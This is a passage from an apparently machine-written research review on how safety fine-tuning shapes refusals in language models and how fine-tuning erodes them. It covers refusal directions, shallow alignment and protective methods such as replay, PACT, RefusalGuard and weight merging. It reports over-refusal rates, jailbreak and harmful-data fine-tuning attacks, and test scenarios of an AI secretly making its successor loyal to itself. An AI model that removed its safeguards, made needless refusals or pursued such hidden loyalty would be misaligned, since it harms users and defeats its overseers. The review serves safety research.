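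Later work found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes research that found families of directions that can control refusal, and other research that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. But steering a model along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

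Even if refusals depend on only a few directions, other skills may depend on the same ones. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that the directions that strongly affect safety amplify both useful and harmful behaviour, and that useful and harmful prompts activate overlapping regions. A small change could therefore still damage other skills.

### Shallow safety alignment

Safety training also seems to change mainly the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on harmful answers to 330 requests. At each token position $k$, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed:

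$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This divergence is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability. Suppose the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 as the first token and the base model gives it 0.10. Treating all other tokens as one, the divergence is 2.16 nats. If the chat model later gives the most likely token a probability of 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.50, the divergence is only 0.02 nats. The real models' divergence was also much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

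A second experiment shows why changing the opening of an answer has a large effect. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for the base Gemma model from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training mostly needs to make them likely to begin one.

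Qi and colleagues also explain why safety training tends to change only the opening of a response. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) do not start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalize.

A change limited to the opening of answers to harmful requests should not affect how a model solves an algebra problem. This is an inference, because the researchers measured the divergence only on harmful answers. The opening can also do a lot of damage if the model starts using it on other requests, as Kim and Kim found with stock refusals. In a reasoning model, the opening comes before all the reasoning, which may be part of why direct refusals did so much damage in that setting.

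Deeper safety training need not reduce general capability much. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the examples, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before turning into a refusal. They mixed in everyday instructions with the model's own earlier answers. An automated jailbreak attack then succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, including deep into the text. Shallow refusals are therefore a result of common training recipes and can be avoided.

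Qi and colleagues also tested the idea on later fine-tuning by penalizing changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. Ordinary training on summaries of conversations raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but with the penalty it rose only to 3.2%. The summaries were nearly as good, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7. On GSM8K, however, the penalty reduced Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, though it did not reduce Gemma's.

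### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose a more general version of this idea. They hypothesize that an unsafe model that can carry out harmful requests already has the knowledge and reasoning it needs, and that safety training therefore only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and to give it a few standard ways to refuse.

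Li and Kim tested this by comparing models' internal states for three versions of a harmful request: alone, followed by the start of a refusal, and followed by the start of a helpful answer. The state for the request alone was closer to the refusal version in models with safety training and closer to the helpful version in models without it. This difference appeared in both early and late layers. They call this evidence necessary but not sufficient, since safety training could also change things that the test does not detect.

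Li and Kim also estimate that only 1.3% to 1.4% of the units in two Llama chat models serve safety alone, while other units serve both safety and usefulness, or neither. They attribute the safety tax to training that takes over units other skills were using. They report that they kept the tax very small by using redundant units, about 20% of the model, for alignment.

The hypothesis best fits plain refusals, where the model chooses between two options. For a safe-completion, the model must also decide how much to say. Reducing toxic language differs from both, since DPO did this mostly through small shifts across many neurons.

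*EvalSafetyGap* accepts that these findings are compatible with a shallow change in the tested models, but points out that they do not show that training affects only style or leaves the circuits behind reasoning unchanged. Evidence that refusals depend on a few components in one model also does not show that another model works the same way.

### Stable rank

If refusals need only a few directions, full fine-tuning may change far more than necessary. Xue and Mirzasoleiman checked this with the stable rank of the weight change, the difference between a weight matrix after training and before it. Any matrix has a set of singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its separate directions. The ordinary rank counts all the values above zero, however tiny. The stable rank gives less weight to the small ones:

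$$\text{stable rank}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a rank of 4 but a stable rank of 103/100 = 1.03, because one singular value is much larger than the others. If all four values were 10, the stable rank would be 4.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that the update from full fine-tuning had an effective rank, measured as stable rank, of roughly 40 to 100. A rank-1 LoRA update, whose stable rank is exactly 1, was enough to make the same model refuse plain harmful requests, so most of the directions in the full update were unnecessary for refusing them.

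This does not prove that the extra directions caused the loss of reasoning. Stable rank measures how widely a change is spread, not how large it is, so a tiny, harmless change could have a stable rank of 100. The rank-1 limit also applies to each matrix separately, not to the whole model. Training three matrices in each of the model's 48 layers gives 144 directions, although training just one matrix in each of 16 middle layers worked almost as well.

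### A linear model of LoRA

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of why LoRA spares reasoning. It replaces the language model with a single matrix that turns inputs into predictions, as in linear regression. The matrix starts out perfect at an old task, which stands for reasoning, and then trains on a new one, which stands for refusing. The theory makes three main assumptions:

- The useful parts of the inputs for the two tasks lie in completely separate directions.
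- Each task's inputs also contain a little noise, which is much weaker than the other task's signal.
- The new task's signal is strong enough, relative to its noise, that LoRA learns the new task before it changes anything else.

Under the first two assumptions, full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly and forgets the old one completely. The noise causes the forgetting because it contains faint traces of the old task's inputs. These traces don't affect the correct answers in the new data, so training to the lowest possible loss removes the matrix's response to them.

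LoRA has only $r$ directions to change, so it uses them first on the new task, where the error is largest. If the new task needs $r_{\text{new}}$ directions and the developer allows more, the surplus goes into erasing the old task. Apart from a term that vanishes as the noise becomes small, the loss on the old task is at most

$$L_{\text{old}} \le C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

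Here $C$ is the loss of a model that has not learned the task, and $d_{\text{old}}$ is the stable rank of the old task's matrix. The loss grows with the surplus rank and shrinks as the old skill spreads over more directions.

If refusing needs one direction and a developer chooses rank 4, the surplus is three. An old skill with a stable rank of 118.5 then loses at most 3/118.5, or 2.5% of $C$. The bound rises to 19% for a stable rank of 15.5. For a stable rank of 1.2 it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used these three stable ranks in simulations. Many choices of rank gave good results on both tasks at the highest stable rank, only a narrow range did at the middle one, and none did at the lowest.

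The theory also sets a minimum rank for learning the new task. If refusing required 40 equally important directions, a rank-1 update would remove at most 2.5% of the new task's loss. In practice, rank-1 updates worked, which supports the idea that plain refusals need few directions.

A second prediction is that LoRA should help less when the old skill is simpler. This fits the result for the small chat model, where LoRA lost its advantage. But nobody has measured the stable rank of "reasoning" or "instruction following" in a language model. The researchers assume that reasoning has a higher stable rank because they consider it more complex.

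The theory's account of full fine-tuning fits real models less well. Real training stops long before the lowest possible loss. Xie and colleagues recovered about three-quarters of the lost reasoning by rewriting the refusals in the model's own words. The linear model cannot explain this recovery, because in that model full fine-tuning always erases the old task. Its assumption that the two tasks use separate directions also conflicts with the evidence that safety and usefulness overlap.

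### A theory of safety-capability trade-offs

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite order, in which a developer fine-tunes an already safe model for a task. Its theory covers two strategies for keeping the model safe. With a loss constraint, the developer trains on the task while keeping the loss low on a set of safety examples. With a parameter constraint, the developer uses no safety data but keeps the new weights within a fixed distance of the original weights.

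For the loss constraint, the theory assumes that the model's log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can represent the right answers in every dataset exactly. The developer may not have the original safety data, so a substitute has to serve. The bound on the loss of safety becomes smaller when the substitute has similar prompts and answers to the original, and when the safety loss has a higher weight $\lambda$ in training. A higher weight also loosens the bound on lost capability:

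$$\text{capability gap} \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big)$$

The capability gap is the model's loss on the task data minus the lowest possible loss. The sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. $\hat{D}(x)$ is prompt $x$'s share of the safety data, and the divergence measures how much the two datasets' answers to that prompt differ. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 2% of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, with a divergence of 3 nats, the gap is at most 0.5 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.03 nats. If the datasets share no prompts, the gap is zero.

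That last result depends on the model being able to represent everything exactly. Real models cannot do this, as the losses in reasoning models after direct-refusal training show.

For the parameter constraint, the result depends on the local loss landscape, meaning how quickly the loss changes as the weights move away from their starting point. The theory assumes that within the allowed distance $\epsilon$, the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance:

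$$\text{safety gap} \le L_s\, \epsilon + \text{original safety gap}$$

With $L_s = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, fine-tuning can add at most 0.5 nats to the safety gap. A steeper landscape therefore requires a tighter limit, which leaves less room to learn the task. Chen and colleagues also assume that the task loss changes smoothly, which lets them estimate how much the model can still learn. Their formula applies only if the limit allows a full training step of the size they assume.

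Distance alone is a rough guide to the damage, because some directions matter more than others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) assumes that a skill such as safe behaviour depends on a few sensitive directions, and shows that the damage then grows with the square of the distance moved along them. Movement in other directions would do almost no damage. Sun and colleagues use gradient projection, which relies on a similar idea, to protect general skills during safety training.

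Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama-2-7B, using Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, as the "safety" data instead of refusals. They measured only losses, not harmful answers or benchmark scores. As predicted, substitute data with answers by GPT-4 preserved the original behaviour better than the same prompts with answers by an older model. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with Orca, gave a smaller capability gap than fine-tuning on Alpaca, which overlaps more. The parameter constraint protected the original behaviour well but left the model worse at the new task. These results support the roles of data similarity and overlap in general, but don't show how large either effect is for safety.

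For a final safety stage, the roles are reversed, since the developer needs to protect capability. OpenAI's use of pretraining text during RLHF resembles the loss constraint, and the pull towards the original weights in Latif and colleagues' ESPG method resembles the parameter constraint. Both reduced the loss of capability. However, the theory gives only upper bounds on how large a loss could be, so it does not prove that some loss is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the paper's title.

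### SFT, reasoning and ORPO compared

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) tested whether the training method changes how refusals work inside a model. It reported results for three base models, each trained in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, but it needs no reference model. Each cell of the table gives the success rate of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, then the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model refused.

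| Model | Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO gave the best protection against jailbreaks, and reasoning reduced needless refusals compared with ordinary SFT. The comparison between ORPO and SFT is not fully controlled, because the SFT versions trained on 20,000 examples, 16,000 of them everyday instructions, while ORPO used 11,179 examples built from a safety dataset.

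The training method also affected the models' internals. In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by SFT with reasoning. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect on refusals after SFT, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLP layers. In Gemma, both methods spread it fairly evenly.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested more directly whether refusals and knowledge can be separated. They added the refusal direction to the models' states, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and tested the models on 200 MMLU questions. In Gemma trained with reasoning, jailbreak success fell from 36.0% to 17.2%, while the MMLU score barely changed, from 43.0% to 42.5%. In Qwen after SFT, jailbreak success fell from 32.8% to 5.6%, but the MMLU score fell from 59.0% to 30.0%. Llama's MMLU scores fell to between 0%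 and 4% after all three kinds of training, with the direction added at half the strength used for the other two models. Refusals seem largely separate from knowledge in Gemma but not in Llama.

The researchers conclude that no method met three conditions at once: refusals that do not depend on a few components, safety gains without a loss of capability, and behaviour that is easy to correct with small, targeted edits. Models trained using SFT with reasoning were the easiest to correct, but their answers take more computation. Models trained with ORPO refused too many harmless questions. Changing a single attention head did little for safety in Gemma and made Llama produce repetitive nonsense.

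They call this a trilemma, but tests of three methods on three models of similar size cannot show that the conditions conflict in principle. Better editing methods might make the same models easier to correct. The evidence on capability is especially weak. The paper gives no MMLU scores for the base models, so it does not show how much any of the three methods reduced capability. Even without steering, Qwen's MMLU score after ORPO was 49.5% in one test set-up and 57.0% in another, a gap as large as many of the differences between methods.

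## Comparing a final stage with earlier, mixed or training-free methods

Instead of training for safety last, developers can add safety data before or during task fine-tuning, limit what that fine-tuning changes, or edit the weights afterwards without training. In most tests with harmless task data, these methods prevented or undid much of the damage to refusals and lowered task accuracy by zero to four points. But none of the experiments compares its method with a final safety stage that uses the same model, data and amount of computation, and few report MMLU scores.

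### Safety data during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the stories a model reads about AI affect its behaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on ordinary text and synthetic documents in which an AI has a tempting chance to do wrong but acts well. In a typical one, an AI designing its successor could secretly make it loyal to itself, but makes it follow the developers' goals instead. The models saw about one token of these documents for every 100 tokens of ordinary text.

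The researchers gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included ordinary safety data. After this training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%.

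The questions covered deception and power-seeking, not requests for help with crime, so the result is weak evidence about refusals. The later safety data focused on misuse and toxic language, and it did not further reduce the second model's misalignment. Alignment pretraining therefore seems to supplement refusal training rather than replace it.

Tice and colleagues also varied when the documents entered training. The table gives capability scores, in per cent, after SFT and DPO. Midtraining is a shorter phase after pretraining that uses better text.

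| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Average of seven tests | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 49 | 53 | 66 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 45 | 51 | 55 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 47 | 47 | 58 |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 47 | 47 | 63 |

Tice and colleagues describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged, which is fair for the version that saw the documents throughout, but the two late versions lost six points, about a fifth of their margin above guessing. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large on the full test, though differences between training runs might, since the researchers trained each version only once. PIQA shows the opposite pattern. Its questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%, and the version that saw the documents throughout lost 11 of its 16 points above that level.

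Adding the documents late worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Without a system prompt, the model trained on them after midtraining chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. However, the late version was trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text, so the difference could reflect quantity as well as timing. The two late versions are easier to compare because they used the same documents, and they had the same average and MMLU scores.

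Other evidence also suggests that pretraining affects how well later safety training works. In Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts, DPO reduced toxicity far more in the model whose pretraining data included toxic text.

### Choosing safety examples to mix in

A company that starts from an open model can't change how the model was pretrained, but it can mix safety examples into its own task data. Bianchi and colleagues showed that a few hundred of these examples are enough to make a model much safer. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which examples to choose.

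Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, keeps only examples in which the model refuses a harmful instruction, then draws equally from each category of harm. They added the selected examples to 20,000 everyday instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA. With 150 safety examples and a batch size of 128, each training step included about one refusal on average. The table shows how often jailbreaks from SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark, succeeded after this fine-tuning.

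| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Behaviour-aware sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most with 150 examples, the only sample size where the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. But 250 random examples worked better than 150 selected ones, so the method is mainly useful when safety examples are scarce. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% extra data, but that reduction matches a result for 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

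The model also appears to have been base Llama 2, not the chat version. If so, the experiment shows how to teach refusals during task fine-tuning, not how to preserve existing ones.

### Safety data written by the model itself

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, started from chat models, whose developers rarely publish the original safety data. Their method uses generative replay, in which a model writes its own substitute for the missing data:

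1. Prompt the chat model to write requests on safety topics, then have it answer them.
2. Remove duplicates, irrelevant requests and probable nonsense.
3. Use a safety classifier to find unsafe answers, and replace these with safe ones.
4. Mix the result into the task data so that it makes up 10% of the examples.

For example, Llama 3 generated a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel and then a response agreeing to help. The classifier flagged the response, so the training data taught the model to refuse the request. Many people would consider that request harmless, so this step could increase needless refusals.

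The researchers fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table gives averages over the five tasks, without and with the replayed safety data.

| Model | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% → 0.5% | 59.7% → 59.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% → 0.6% | 64.8% → 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% → 10.7% | 71.7% → 71.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% → 13.7% | 60.6% → 57.4% |

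Three models became safer with almost no loss in task performance. Mistral lost about three points on average, mostly because its accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, fell from 82% to 73%.

In Llama 3, correcting the unsafe answers reduced harmful output far more than replaying the safe ones. Replaying the data without filtering or correction lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and correcting them lowered it to 0.6%. The method therefore works partly as new safety training, not just as protection against forgetting.

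OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public. Mixing in that data gave a harmful rate of 0.6%, about the same as the 0.5% with replay. Other public datasets were less reliable. Adding BeaverTails to Llama 3's task data raised its harmful rate to 31.6%, about five times the rate with no safety data.

More replay did not always improve safety. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of replayed data from 10% to 30% in Llama 3's mathematics training, harmful answers to jailbreaks rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suggest that the extra data adds noise. Another possible cause is that the corrected answers ran out, since fewer than a tenth of the model's original answers were unsafe.

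### Limits on safety-related tokens

A developer can restrict what task fine-tuning changes instead of adding safety data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, developed PACT, which protects about 50 tokens associated with refusals, such as "I" and "cannot". They chose the tokens whose probability differed most between a chat model and its base model on harmful requests.

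During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty when the model's probabilities for these tokens move away from the original chat model's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Suppose there are only two protected tokens, and the original model splits their probability 90% to 10%. If fine-tuning changes this to 50% each, the divergence is 0.37 nats. With $\lambda = 3$, the value used in the experiments, the penalty adds 1.1 to the loss. The penalty does not apply to other tokens. The full method also weights the tokens most strongly linked to safety more heavily, and partly hides the user's request from the original model so that a harmful example does not distort the comparison.

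Most of the tests simulate a customer who uploads harmful data. When 10% of the mathematics examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave an attack success rate of 94.5% on HarmBench. PACT reduced this to 29.5%, still well above the original model's 7%, and kept mathematics accuracy about the same (80.9%, compared with 81.7% for ordinary fine-tuning). Qi and colleagues' penalty on the opening tokens reduced attack success only to 80% and left accuracy at 56%, no better than before fine-tuning.

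PACT was tested on harmless data only once, in a news classification task. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the model's safety there, so PACT had little to fix. Attack success was 6% with PACT and 8% without it, and accuracy was 88.6% with PACT and 90.9% without it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so this test does not show whether PACT helps when the data are harmless.

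### Limits on internal states

*RefusalGuard* protects the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. It freezes the original weights and trains small edits to the states at selected layers. It then penalizes the part of each edit, $\delta$, that lies along directions associated with refusing:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \lVert P\delta \rVert^2$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of the edit along those directions. If the refusal direction is (1, 0), an edit of (0.3, 0.4) has a penalty of 0.09 before weighting, while an edit of (0, 0.5) has none, although both edits are the same size.

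The table compares ordinary LoRA with this method after training on harmless data. The attack success rates are for AdvBench's plain harmful requests.

| Model and task | Attack success, LoRA → RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school mathematics | 36.0% → 3.5% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35.0% → 4.0% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
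| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 37.0% → 4.8% | 82.7% → 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, grade-school mathematics | 42.0% → 5.0% | 78.0% → 74.3% |

This comparison changes both the training method and the penalty. A separate experiment on Llama changes only the penalty's strength. Attack success was 41% with no penalty, 12% with a moderate one and 7% with the strongest, while the utility score fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. The penalty therefore seems to provide much of the protection.

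The accuracy figures may be unreliable, because the paper defines exact match as stricter than accuracy yet reports higher exact-match scores than accuracy scores in mathematics. Capability also dropped more in a stress test with just ten harmful training examples. Attack success on AdvBench fell from 70.5% with LoRA to 0.9%, but Llama scored 6.5 to 9 points lower than with LoRA on three capability tests.

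### Averaging the weights

A company may discover the loss of refusals only after fine-tuning. If it still has the original chat model, it can average the two sets of weights. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used the formula

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

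If a weight was 0.40 originally and 0.60 after fine-tuning, then $\lambda = 0.7$ gives 0.54, so the merged model keeps 70% of the change. A suitable $\lambda$ may preserve most of the new skill while restoring most of the refusals, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Farn and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by testing values from 0.1 to 0.9 on task data. Their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are averages over three training runs. They counted harmful answers to the same 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used. The medical score measures how similar the model's answers are to doctors' answers.

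| Task and measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, accuracy | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| Reasoning, harmful answers | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical conversations, similarity | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Medical conversations, harmful answers | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Coding, solved within ten attempts | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% |
| Coding, harmful answers | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |

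Merging made the model safer in all three tasks and slightly improved its task scores. It also restored much of the instruction following, measured by IFEval, that fine-tuning had damaged. This is an advantage over a final safety stage, which often lowers IFEval scores. However, the merged models were still less safe than the original model, and Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

After the medical training, 4.1% of answers were harmful with the simple average, compared with 23% to 24% with two more complicated averaging formulas. Since the researchers selected $\lambda$ for task performance, a developer who also checked safety might choose a different value.

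### Writing refusals back into the weights

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, introduced a more targeted repair called SPECTRA. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the original chat model and uses it to change the attention and MLP output matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W$$

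The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the directions that are most active when the model answers harmful requests. The edit adds $\alpha\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\, r$ to the layer's original output $h$. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a harmful request for which $\Pi h = (2, 1)$ gets a push of (1, 0) towards refusing, while a harmless request for which $\Pi h = (0.1, 0.3)$ gets only (0.05, 0). The edit amplifies an existing signal, so it should work poorly if fine-tuning has removed that signal.

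Chhabra and colleagues tested five public models adapted for medicine, law or finance. The table gives attack success rates for three of them before and after the repair. GCG is an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request.

| Model | GCG | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
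| Llama 2 7B, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |

The repair worked very well on the Gemma model but did little for the Llama finance model, whose results on two other attacks did not change. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ and the size of $\Pi$ separately for each model, so a company that applied the method without such tuning might see less improvement.

Most capability scores changed by no more than two or three points. The Gemma finance model dropped the most, from 91% to 86% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. The scores are consistent with a test of only 200 questions. If so, even a five-point drop could be chance, and a real loss of that size could go unnoticed. Needless refusals rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average, but Chhabra and colleagues measured them on everyday instructions, which are an easier test than borderline questions like those in XSTest.

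### What the comparisons leave open

The methods cannot be ranked from these figures because the experiments use different models, fine-tuning data, harmful requests and judges, and start from very different levels of damage. A method that cuts attack success from 36% to 4% is not necessarily better than one that cuts it from 8% to 6%, because the second had less damage to repair.

Mixed, constrained and training-free methods are also hard to compare with a final safety stage, because the experiments measure different things. Most studies of a final stage on chat models report MMLU but do not start from a model with a newly learned specialty. Studies of the other methods usually report accuracy in the specialty but not MMLU. A company could therefore find good evidence that replay preserves its model's mathematics and that a final stage preserves general knowledge, but not know which does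 better on both.

The closest comparison comes from two studies of reasoning models. Yong and Bach's mixed training caused no loss on two reasoning tests, while Huang and colleagues' final stage lowered accuracy. But Huang and colleagues used 20 times as many safety examples and a larger model. The timing of the safety training may have contributed to the difference, as may the amount and style of the data. A fair test would train the same model on the same safety examples before, during or after task fine-tuning, for the same number of steps.

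### Who can use each method

The choice often depends less on these results than on which data and weights a developer has.

| Situation | Available methods | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with the full training pipeline | All of them | A pretraining experiment takes about 20,000 GPU hours per model |
| Company fine-tuning an open chat model | Mixed data, constraints, averaging, refusal repair or a final stage | The original safety data are usually secret, and PACT also needs the base model |
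| Company using somebody else's fine-tuned open model | Averaging, refusal repair or a final stage | Averaging and repair also need the original chat model |
| Provider of a fine-tuning service | Mixed data, constraints, averaging, refusal repair or a final stage | Customers may upload harmful data, and the provider may not know how they measure success |

Training-free methods save less money than one might expect, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' DPO runs cost so little that computation is rarely the main reason to avoid a final stage. The bigger saving is in data. Averaging needs no safety examples, while SPECTRA needs harmful and harmless prompts to find its directions but no training on refusals.

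A customer of a fine-tuning service who has no access to the weights can only add safety examples to the uploaded data. The provider controls the training and can apply a constraint to every job, which matters most when a customer wants to remove the model's refusals. Of the methods compared here, only PACT and RefusalGuard were tested with harmful training data, so the results for replay, averaging and SPECTRA do not show how well those methods would work against such a customer.
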